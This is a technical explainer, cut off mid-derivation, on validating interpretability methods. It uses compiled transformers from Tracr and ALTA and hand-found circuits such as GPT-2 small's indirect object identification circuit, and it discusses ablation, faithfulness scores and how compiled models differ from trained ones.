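# Testing interpretability methods on compiled and hand-constructed networks: what carries over to trained models

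## Why interpretability methods are tested on networks whose workings are known

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the network's weights a little at a time until its errors on a set of examples are small, leaving a very long list of numbers. An interpretability method takes such a network and returns a claim about how it works, for instance that only a few of its components contribute to its outputs.

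An explanation of how a network works is hard to check when the model is naturally trained, meaning that it has learned from its task or from text with no constraint on its internal algorithm. There is no known correct explanation to compare it with. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) liken this to designing a microscope lens with no familiar object to test it on. Their compiler turns a human-readable program into the weights of a network, so that a researcher can run an interpretability method on the network and compare the resulting explanation with the program.

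### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the sequence. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If the stream holds x and a layer outputs y, the next layer reads x + y. Because layers only add to the stream, the ninth layer can still use a result from the first.

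Attention layers and MLP layers take turns. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it may read from (in a language model, that position and the ones before it), takes the weighted average of what the stream holds there, and adds a transformed copy to the stream. Write X for the matrix that has one stream vector per row. The head computes

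A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ)

and adds A X W_OV to the stream. The softmax turns each row of raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. So the matrix W_QK settles where the head looks ("attends", in the jargon), and W_OV settles what it writes.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

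### What a claim about a circuit looks like

Interpretability researchers usually study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", who receives the drink. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

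A simple algorithm would solve this task: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads perform most of this computation. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend back to the first and write its position into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to both Johns. The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The remaining heads include some that detect the repeated name in a second way and, oddly, two that make the right answer less likely.

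A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Researchers draw the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds a later node's input. Each layer takes as input the sum of all earlier outputs, so every node has an edge to every node in later layers, and the graph has tens of thousands of edges.

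Finding circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have developed circuit discovery, the automatic search for the circuit behind a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with the model's full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour, then measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. One trial used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand.

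### Ablation and the faithfulness score

The swap in ACDC is an ablation, which replaces a component's activation (its output on a given input) with another value to see what changes. Three replacement values are common.

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. This is simple, but nothing makes zero a neutral value, and later components may depend on the usual output of the ablated one as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.
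- Mean ablation puts in the component's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. For IOI the reference set had the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so the averages kept the grammar and lost any trace of a repeated name.
- An interchange intervention, or resample ablation, puts in the value that the component takes on one other input. The case for it, which Conmy and colleagues accept, is that the network really does produce this value in ordinary running, while zeros and averages may lie far from anything the later layers ever receive.

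Ablation gives researchers a way to score a proposed circuit without knowing the true one: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define this faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The score is 0 if the circuit recovers none of the performance and 1 if it performs like the full model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the ∅ terms. Their circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the full model's performance.

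A circuit can score 87% for faithfulness and still omit important parts of the mechanism. In a toy example from Wang and colleagues, a network runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either of them does. One circuit alone is then perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only that one misses half of the mechanism. GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer was about as faithful as the full one.

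They therefore set a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform alike when the same heads are ablated in both. Ablating randomly chosen heads, or whole families of heads, produced only small gaps in performance. A search for heads that would maximize the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The researchers themselves say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

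The faithfulness score also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into any such measurement, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. Varying the choices on published circuits, including the one for IOI, often changed the scores substantially, and they concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The prompt that supplies the replacement values also matters. Mueller and colleagues point out that if this prompt only replaces one of the original names with a random one, the test is whether the circuit picks the right name over a random one, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

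### Hand-found circuits as the answer key

The other fallback is to treat a circuit that people found by hand as correct. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC this way on three behaviours of trained models, and also tested it on two compiled models. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also uses hand-found circuits as its "reference standard".

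A common grade is the edge AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true circuit edge above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take a network with only five edges, and a method that scores them like this:

| Edge | In the true circuit? | Method's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 0.9 |
| b | yes | 0.4 |
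| c | no | 0.6 |
| d | no | 0.3 |
| e | no | 0.1 |

Two true edges (a and b) and three false ones (c, d and e) make six pairs. Edge a scores higher than all three false edges, while edge b scores higher than d and e but lower than c. The true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The calculation needs no cutoff between "in" and "out", which helps because methods differ in how many edges they keep.

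Now suppose the answer key is wrong because the people who studied this network by hand overlooked b and mistook c for part of the circuit. Their key lists a and c. The same scores rank a and c above the other three edges, so the method gets a perfect AUROC of 1. A better method, which ranks a first, b second and c third, would get 5/6. A method that makes the same mistakes as the key can therefore outscore a more accurate one, and nobody could tell this from the AUROC alone.

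Actual answer keys have weaknesses of this sort. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, yet GPT-2 small can no longer do the IOI task when all MLP layers after the first are removed. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, which earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" in that model's IOI circuit. On 150 samples of general text, the head gave its highest attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be a fair summary of what the head does on IOI sentences, but it is unreliable as ground truth.

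Haklay and colleagues also ran into a newer problem when they built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, to explain the components of published circuits, and graded it against the published explanations. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its accuracy dropped sharply when they scrambled its experimental results heavily enough. Even so, published explanations make a poor test if the model saw them in training.

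Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that a protocol for checking circuits can be trusted only once it has been shown to separate true circuits from false ones. Nobody knows the true circuits in the models people care about, so the protocol has to be tested on networks built for the purpose.

### From hand-set weights to language models

A ground-truth circuit is one that a network uses because somebody built or trained it to. How much a researcher knows for certain about the circuit depends on how the weights were produced, and tends to decrease as networks become more like those trained in the ordinary way.

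| Test subject | Where the weights come from | What people know of its workings |
|---|---|---|
| Network with hand-set weights | A person chooses them | Everything |
| Compiled model | A compiler such as Tracr derives them from a program | Everything, including what each dimension of the residual stream stands for |
| Semi-synthetic model | Gradient descent, under extra losses that force the network to follow a chosen circuit | Which components do what, but not how each does it inside |
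| Small network trained on one task | Gradient descent on the task alone | Whatever researchers have worked out, in good cases most of the algorithm |
| Language model | Gradient descent on text | Fragments, such as the IOI circuit |

Hand-set and compiled networks both count as hand-constructed because training does not shape them. Gupta and colleagues built the semi-synthetic models to have known circuits inside weights that look trained. Small single-task networks have no explanation known for certain to be correct, but the evidence for one can be strong. Lindner and colleagues cite a transformer trained on modular addition, whose performance improved when researchers replaced components with their own idealised versions. That would be hard to explain if the researchers' account of the network were badly wrong.

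Compiled and trained networks differ greatly in how they store what they compute. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, typically as a direction in the residual stream. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others. Trained networks probably use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions in directions that overlap.

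For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading along the second direction is cos 120° = −0.5 instead of 0, but the network can discard negative readings. When the first two are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features are seldom active at the same time. It causes problems for any method that relies on each dimension having one meaning, and a test on a compiled model whose dimensions each have one meaning would never reveal them.

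Lindner and colleagues themselves warn that results on compiled models may not generalise to real ones, and they advise treating such evaluations as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Their usefulness even as a minimum bar depends on how closely trained networks resemble constructed ones, both in their weights and in the algorithms they learn. It also depends on what we can infer about a method's results on a trained network from its success or failure at recovering the circuit of a constructed one.

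## How a program is turned into transformer weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language that can express only what a transformer could compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, and RASP likewise has a single mechanism for doing so. Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights.

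### The RASP language

Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence operation (s-op), a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Of the two built-in s-ops, `tokens` returns the input and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. S-ops correspond roughly to the contents of the residual stream.

Elementwise operations make new s-ops by doing the same calculation at every position separately, as an MLP layer does. For the input "hey", with a length of 3:

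| S-op | h | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | h | e | y |
| `indices` | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `indices + 1` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `length - indices - 1` | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The operation `select` decides which positions each position reads from. It takes two s-ops, the keys and the queries, and a condition that compares them, and it returns a table of ones and zeros, called a selector. There is a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it could read from. For example, `select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)` marks the places where a key from `indices` equals a query from the last row of the table above:

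| Reading position | h (key 0) | e (key 1) | y (key 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h (query 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e (query 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y (query 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The operation `aggregate` then takes a selector and an s-op, and averages the s-op's values over the selected positions in each row. Applied to `tokens`, the selector above returns "yeh", the input in reverse. Where a row selects several positions, the values have to be numbers. The selector `select(indices, indices, <=)` picks each position and all those before it, so aggregating the sequence [10, 20, 30] with it gives running averages:

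| Reading position | 10 | 20 | 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A selector corresponds to an attention pattern, and `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to an attention head. Weiss and colleagues used this correspondence to work out how many layers and heads a program needs. Each `aggregate` becomes a head in a layer after all of its inputs have been computed, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest MLP layer where its inputs are available. They did not derive the weights, which they considered beyond the scope of their work.

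### Tracr's six steps

Lindner and colleagues explain their compiler with a three-line program, `frac_prevs`, that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns it into a transformer as follows.

1. **Trace the graph.** Tracr records which operation depends on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and the output depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.

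2. **Infer the possible values.** The user specifies a vocabulary and a maximum input length, so each s-op has a finite number of possible values. For inputs of up to three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr uses simple rules that sometimes list a value that never occurs, but never miss one that does. It needs the list because it stores variables in two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical.

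3. **Translate each node by itself.** Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. With categorical inputs and outputs, the block is a lookup table. With numerical ones, its first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges, and its second layer gives the right output for each range. A `select` becomes the matrix W_QK of an attention head, and the `aggregate` that uses it becomes W_OV.

4. **Assign the blocks to layers.** The longest path from the input to a node limits how late Tracr has to place it, and further rules of thumb put blocks side by side where they can run in parallel. The resulting order is always correct, but the network is sometimes deeper than it needs to be.

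5. **Lay out the residual stream.** Tracr reserves each variable's separate dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer uses them. (Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing this wasteful layout by training.)

6. **Assemble the matrices.** Up to this point Tracr works in an intermediate language, Craft, where every dimension has a label such as `is_x`. It now merges parallel blocks into single layers, splits W_QK and W_OV into the separate query, key, value and output matrices of a standard transformer, and writes out plain arrays of numbers. The program determines the depth and width of the network.

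### A worked example

Lindner and colleagues run the compiled `frac_prevs` on the sequence bos, x, a, c, x, where "bos" is a special beginning-of-sequence token. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Six encode the token, five encode the position, and one is a constant 1 that later layers can use. The other two hold the variables that the program computes. At the end of the run, the stream contains:

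| Dimension | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:b` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:bos` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:c` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `tokens:pad` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `indices:0` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:2` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `indices:3` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `indices:4` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
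| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The table leaves out the bos position, where `tokens:bos` and `one` are 1 and both computed variables are 0.

The embedding fills in the first twelve rows before any layer runs. Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer, but this program has nothing for attention to do until `is_x` exists, so the first attention layer adds nothing to the stream. The first MLP layer then writes 1 into `is_x` at both positions that hold an "x". The second attention layer does the averaging, with these attention weights:

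| Reading position | bos | x | a | c | x | Average of `is_x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, `is_x` is 1 at two of the four positions, so the head writes 2/4 = 1/2 into `frac_prevs`. The second MLP layer adds nothing, and the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

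### How softmax imitates a selector

The attention weights in that table are very slightly wrong because softmax always gives every position some weight, while a selector contains only ones and zeros. Softmax also makes the weights in each row sum to one, but a RASP selector can have a row of zeros. For example, the first row of `select(indices, indices, <)` is all zeros because no position comes before the first.

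Tracr deals with both problems in the way it builds the attention matrix:

W_QK = 100 × (W_select + W_bos)

W_select gives a score of 1 to each pair of positions that meets the selector's condition and 0 to all others. W_bos gives the bos token a score of 1/2 from every position. The scores are then multiplied by 100, so the selected positions score 100, bos scores 50 and the rest score 0. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If at least one position is selected, bos gets at most e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻²²) times the weight of a selected position, and the unselected positions get far less. If nothing is selected, bos has the highest score and receives practically all the weight. The average is then 0 because `is_x` is 0 at bos, which matches RASP's usual default for an empty row.

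Without the factor of 100, the first "x" would have scores of 1 for itself, 1/2 for bos and 0 for each of the other three tokens. Softmax would turn these scores into weights of about 0.37, 0.22 and 0.14, respectively. The average of `is_x` would then be 0.37 + 0.14, or about 0.5, instead of the correct value of 1. A drawback of the large factor is that small changes in the scores have almost no effect on the weights, which matters for methods that use gradients.

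### Counting with an average

Many programs need to count, but attention can only average. Weiss and colleagues solve this with `selector_width`, which returns the number of ones in each row of a selector. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks, for each position, all positions with the same token, so its width on "hello" is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

Tracr implements the operation with one attention head and one MLP layer. It raises the score of bos from 1/2 to 1, so that bos always ties with the selected positions. If a row selects w positions, the head spreads its attention evenly over w + 1 of them, including bos. It reads a value that is 1 at bos and 0 everywhere else, so its output is

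x = 1/(1 + w)

and the MLP layer recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. At either "l" in "hello", the head attends equally to bos and both l's and outputs 1/3, from which the MLP gets 3 − 1 = 2. The MLP doesn't have to compute reciprocals in general. With inputs of up to five tokens, x can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 1/6, and the layer only has to give the right answer for those.

One of Lindner and colleagues' Tracr examples sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the first attention and MLP layers count how many others are smaller, which gives its position in the sorted list, counting from zero. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. The second attention layer then moves each number to its position. The MLP has to store the count as a one-hot variable because Tracr's attention heads only accept categorical keys and queries.

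### What is known by construction

For a compiled model, the compiler's own records supply the correct explanation. They list which component computes each variable, which variables it reads, and which dimensions hold the result. For `frac_prevs`, they amount to this:

| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 1 | nothing | nothing |
| MLP layer 1 | the token dimensions | `is_x` |
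| Attention layer 2 | the position dimensions, to decide where to attend, and `is_x`, to decide what to average | `frac_prevs` |
| MLP layer 2 | nothing | nothing |

These records give the ground-truth circuit, which has edges from the embedding to the first MLP layer and to the second attention layer, from that MLP layer to that attention layer, and from that attention layer to the output. Any edge from the first attention layer is not in the circuit. A researcher can therefore compute a circuit discovery method's edge AUROC without having to judge which edges matter. Researchers can also use the records to check finer claims, such as whether a certain direction in the residual stream after the first MLP layer encodes whether the token is an "x".

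*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used Tracr to compile two RASP programs that both detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b", but by different mechanisms. The compiled models' outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of a's and b's up to length four. Nobody could tell the models apart from these outputs, but the compiler's records show which mechanism each one uses.

### What the language cannot express

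RASP programs return one definite output for each input, while the circuits in a language model often make some tokens more or less likely, as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small does. Lindner and colleagues note that RASP, and hence Tracr, cannot model this probabilistic computation, though they think an extension might.

RASP also lacks graded attention. A RASP selector either includes a position or leaves it out, and all included positions count equally, whereas a trained head can put 70% of its attention on one token and 20% on another. This limits which algorithms RASP can express, and it can make programs longer. Weiss and colleagues' program for checking whether two kinds of brackets match needs four layers. Three layers were enough with an extra operation that picks the highest-scoring of the selected positions, which softmax can do but RASP cannot.

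Tracr also restricts how programs can combine selectors. RASP lets a programmer join selectors with "and" or "or", but an attention head has only one score for each pair of positions. If a compiler adds the scores of two selectors, pairs that meet both conditions score 2 and pairs that meet one score 1. After scaling, these become 200 and 100, so softmax gives practically all the weight to pairs that meet both. That is right for "and" but wrong for "or", which should weight all these pairs equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that, outside some special cases, no choice of W_QK gives a correct "or" when the two selectors use separate variables. Tracr therefore rejects most combinations of selectors. The programmer can instead merge the variables into one whose values are pairs, but merging variables with 10 and 20 possible values takes 200 dimensions. Even so, Lindner and colleagues were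 able to rewrite and compile programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper.

Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales the stream vector at each position to a standard size before a layer uses it. Rescaling would interfere with Tracr's numerical variables. If one dimension of the stream stores 1/3, rescaling would change it by an amount that depends on the other values at that position, so the next layer would no longer receive 1/3.

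Language models have become less like Tracr's transformers since 2023. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists assumptions in Tracr that newer architectures break. Tracr needs MLP layers with biases (constants added to their inputs), which many recent models leave out. It also adds each token's position to the residual stream at the start, while many recent models encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside the attention heads. *A CPU Inside an LLM* proposes compiling circuits directly into the weights of an existing language model, without any training. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains an existing language model to reproduce the internal representations of a compiled one. In both cases, the known algorithm is part of a much larger network that nobody fully understands.

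### The supply of programs

Testing a method properly takes many models, and RASP programs are hard to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write them. Their collection contains 121 programs and the transformers compiled from them. One program, for example, replaces each element of a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. Most programs make 3 to 10 calls to RASP functions, and the longest makes 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

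A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors, agree with an equivalent Python function on 1,000 test inputs, pass Tracr's built-in validator, and compile to weights. The compiled transformer then had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs. This last check matters because a correct program can compile to a network that gives wrong answers, and the program would then not be an accurate description of what the network computes.

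An early-2024 version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the 121 RASP programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. They then put 20 of the programs into the prompt as examples and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo, with five attempts at each, got 57 right, mostly the easier ones. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer suspected that the models had seen too little RASP in training, and expected the problem to shrink as models improved. The models are now more than two years old, so these results are of historical interest only.

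Other researchers generate programs at random by recombining a few basic operations. This produces many programs, but Thurnherr and Scheurer object that the resulting models are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. A more recent alternative is automatic search. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents a tool that finds programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP, from examples of sequences the program should accept or reject. The tool can also check whether two programs accept exactly the same sequences. It took at most 300 seconds for both tasks together on each of the paper's benchmarks.

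The number of models needed depends on their use. About a hundred may be enough to compare a few circuit discovery methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tries to train a neural network to find circuits in models it has not seen before. Even INTERPBENCH, Gupta and colleagues' collection of semi-synthetic models, had too few distinct cases for this, so the researchers had to add new ones.

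### ALTA, a later compiler

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr, mainly to study which algorithms transformers can express and which they can learn. An ALTA program consists of a list of variables, a list of attention heads, and a function that updates the variables at each position.

ALTA differs from Tracr mainly in using the same weights in every layer, so the network repeats the same program step. This gives ALTA the loops that RASP lacks. One of Shaw and colleagues' examples computes parity, which is whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own digit as its `parity`, and only the first position is marked as done. In each layer, any unfinished position whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's parity with its own digit and becomes done. For the input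 [1, 0, 1], the first layer updates the second position and gives [1, 1, 1], and the second layer updates the third and gives [1, 1, 0]. The final 0 is correct because the input contains two ones. A sequence of N digits takes N − 1 layers, and the network can stop as soon as every position is done.

Tracr gives each step of a program a separate variable with its own dimensions in the residual stream, whereas ALTA reuses dimensions, overwriting a variable such as `parity` at each layer. To tell what an ALTA model has computed, one therefore needs to know the layer as well as the dimension.

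Tracr and ALTA also construct MLP layers differently. When a function has several inputs, Tracr builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of their values, so the table grows very quickly as inputs are added. ALTA instead uses a list of rules, each of which mentions only the variables relevant to it. A program that recognises 1,000 five-letter words would need 26⁵ (nearly 12 million) entries in a complete table, but only 1,000 rules in ALTA. Shaw and colleagues' largest demonstration is a program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet its MLP layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The drawback is that the longest commands take up to 512 layers.

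Each rule becomes one hidden unit in the MLP layer. In the parity program, one rule sets the current position's parity to 0 if that position is not done, its left neighbour is done, and both have parity 1. The unit for this rule adds up the four dimensions that represent these conditions and subtracts 3. It replaces negative results with 0, so its output is 1 if all four conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When the unit is active, it adds 1 to the dimension for "parity is 0" and subtracts 1 from the dimension for "parity is 1". A researcher therefore knows what every hidden unit in these layers does.

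ALTA's `select` is simpler than RASP's because it can only check whether a key equals a query or belongs to a set of values. A position can still attend to itself and all earlier positions, but the program has to give it a variable that holds the set of those positions. ALTA also has no bos token for a head to attend to when it selects nothing. The head's output is then undefined, and the interpreter reports an error if a later step tries to use it.

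The two compilers otherwise have the same limits. ALTA also treats attention as all or nothing, multiplies the attention scores by 100 by default, leaves out layer normalisation and cannot represent probabilities over outputs. Shaw and colleagues suggest that ALTA could supply test cases for interpretability tools but, like Lindner and colleagues, they are cautious about how closely compiled models resemble trained ones.

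## How compiled networks differ from trained ones, and which methods that helps or harms

A method can pass a test on a compiled model simply because the model is unusually easy to interpret. Lindner and colleagues warn of this, and add that a method might also depend on something that trained models have and compiled ones lack. It would then fail the test even though it works where it matters. Seven differences between the two kinds of network affect how hard a test is:

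| Property of compiled models | Easier test for | Harder test, or no test, for |
|---|---|---|
| Variables lie on coordinate axes | Methods that read single coordinates | |
| No superposition | Methods that read or ablate single directions | Methods that untangle overlapping features |
| Attention is all or nothing | Methods that interpret heads by where they attend | Methods that estimate effects from gradients |
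| No layer normalisation | Methods that add up each component's contribution | Methods that correct for normalisation |
| Most weights and activations are zero | Zero ablation, and any method with a cutoff | Methods that rank weak effects |
| One task per model | Methods that pick out whatever is active | Methods that separate one task from others |
| Each variable is computed once | Methods that ablate one component at a time | Methods that search for backups |

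### Variables on coordinate axes

Tracr gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher can find the value of `is_x` in the `frac_prevs` model by reading one number. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this model with each coordinate as a separate node, and the resulting graph contained only nodes that the model uses.

The computation itself does not depend on this layout, as a short demonstration shows (the author's own arithmetic). Take any rotation matrix R, for which R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, and multiply every vector in the stream by R. To compensate, replace each head's W_QK with Rᵀ W_QK R and its W_OV with Rᵀ W_OV R. The attention scores are then

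(XR)(Rᵀ W_QK R)(XR)ᵀ = X W_QK Xᵀ

as before, and the head writes its old output multiplied by R. Similar changes to the embedding, the MLP layers and the final readout complete the rotation, so the new model gives the same answer as the old one on every input.

Now rotate only the two coordinates `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are u = (`is_x` + `frac_prevs`)/√2 and v = (`frac_prevs` − `is_x`)/√2. For the sequence x, a, c, x, they hold:

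| Quantity | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| u | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| v | 0 | 0.35 | 0.24 | −0.35 |

The model still gets the right answer, because its readout now computes (u + v)/√2, which equals `frac_prevs`. But no single coordinate holds the fraction any more. For example, v is 0.35 at "a" and −0.35 at the second "x", though the fraction is 1/2 at both. And v is 0 at the first "x", where the fraction is 1, but would also be 0 if the sequence began with "a", where the fraction would be 0. A method that looks for a single coordinate that stores the fraction therefore fails.

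Rotation doesn't affect methods that work with whole vectors. A linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a variable from all the coordinates together, can recover the fraction by giving u and v equal weight. ACDC also returns the same circuit as before if its nodes are whole heads and MLP layers. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotation as a simple way to make compiled models less transparent, and it is also an easy way to check whether a method's success depends on the layout. It doesn't change the hidden units inside the MLP layers, though. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so these units keep whatever meaning the compiler gave them.

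### No superposition

A compiled model's variables remain at right angles to each other even after a rotation, so a probe for one variable gets no interference from the others, and a researcher can ablate one direction without disturbing the rest. Neither is true if features overlap, as they probably do in language models.

Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Their main purpose is to undo superposition, so an ordinary Tracr model, which has none, is a poor test of them. Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate sparse autoencoders even on their semi-synthetic models, because a model that does one small task has too few features for a meaningful result.

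Lindner and colleagues tried to create superposition by compressing compiled models. They trained a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. They kept all other weights fixed. The training penalised differences from the original model in the final output and in every layer's output.

The `frac_prevs` model needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to perform essentially as well as it did before compression. When it was compressed to 8, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had separate dimensions, though the directions for `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlapped somewhat, presumably because the two variables carry almost the same information. The compressed model dropped the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't require, and stored the positions in overlapping directions.

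Compression can also change the algorithm. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. It seems to have stored each number's target position as a single number instead of the one-hot code the compiled model used. The compiler's records therefore no longer described the model's computation exactly. Gupta and colleagues also object that components that were entirely zero before compression are still there afterwards.

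### All-or-nothing attention

Ablating every edge of a large model separately takes a long time, so some methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients. They multiply the gradient of the output with respect to an activation by the change an ablation would make to that activation, which gives a first-order estimate of the ablation's effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for edges, and the head importance score for pruning (HISP) does it for whole components. The estimate is good when the output changes roughly linearly, but it is less reliable for Tracr's attention, which tends to change abruptly.

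Suppose that a head chooses between two positions, and that one of them scores g higher than the other (this demonstration is also the author's own arithmetic). The higher-scoring position gets the attention weight

a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

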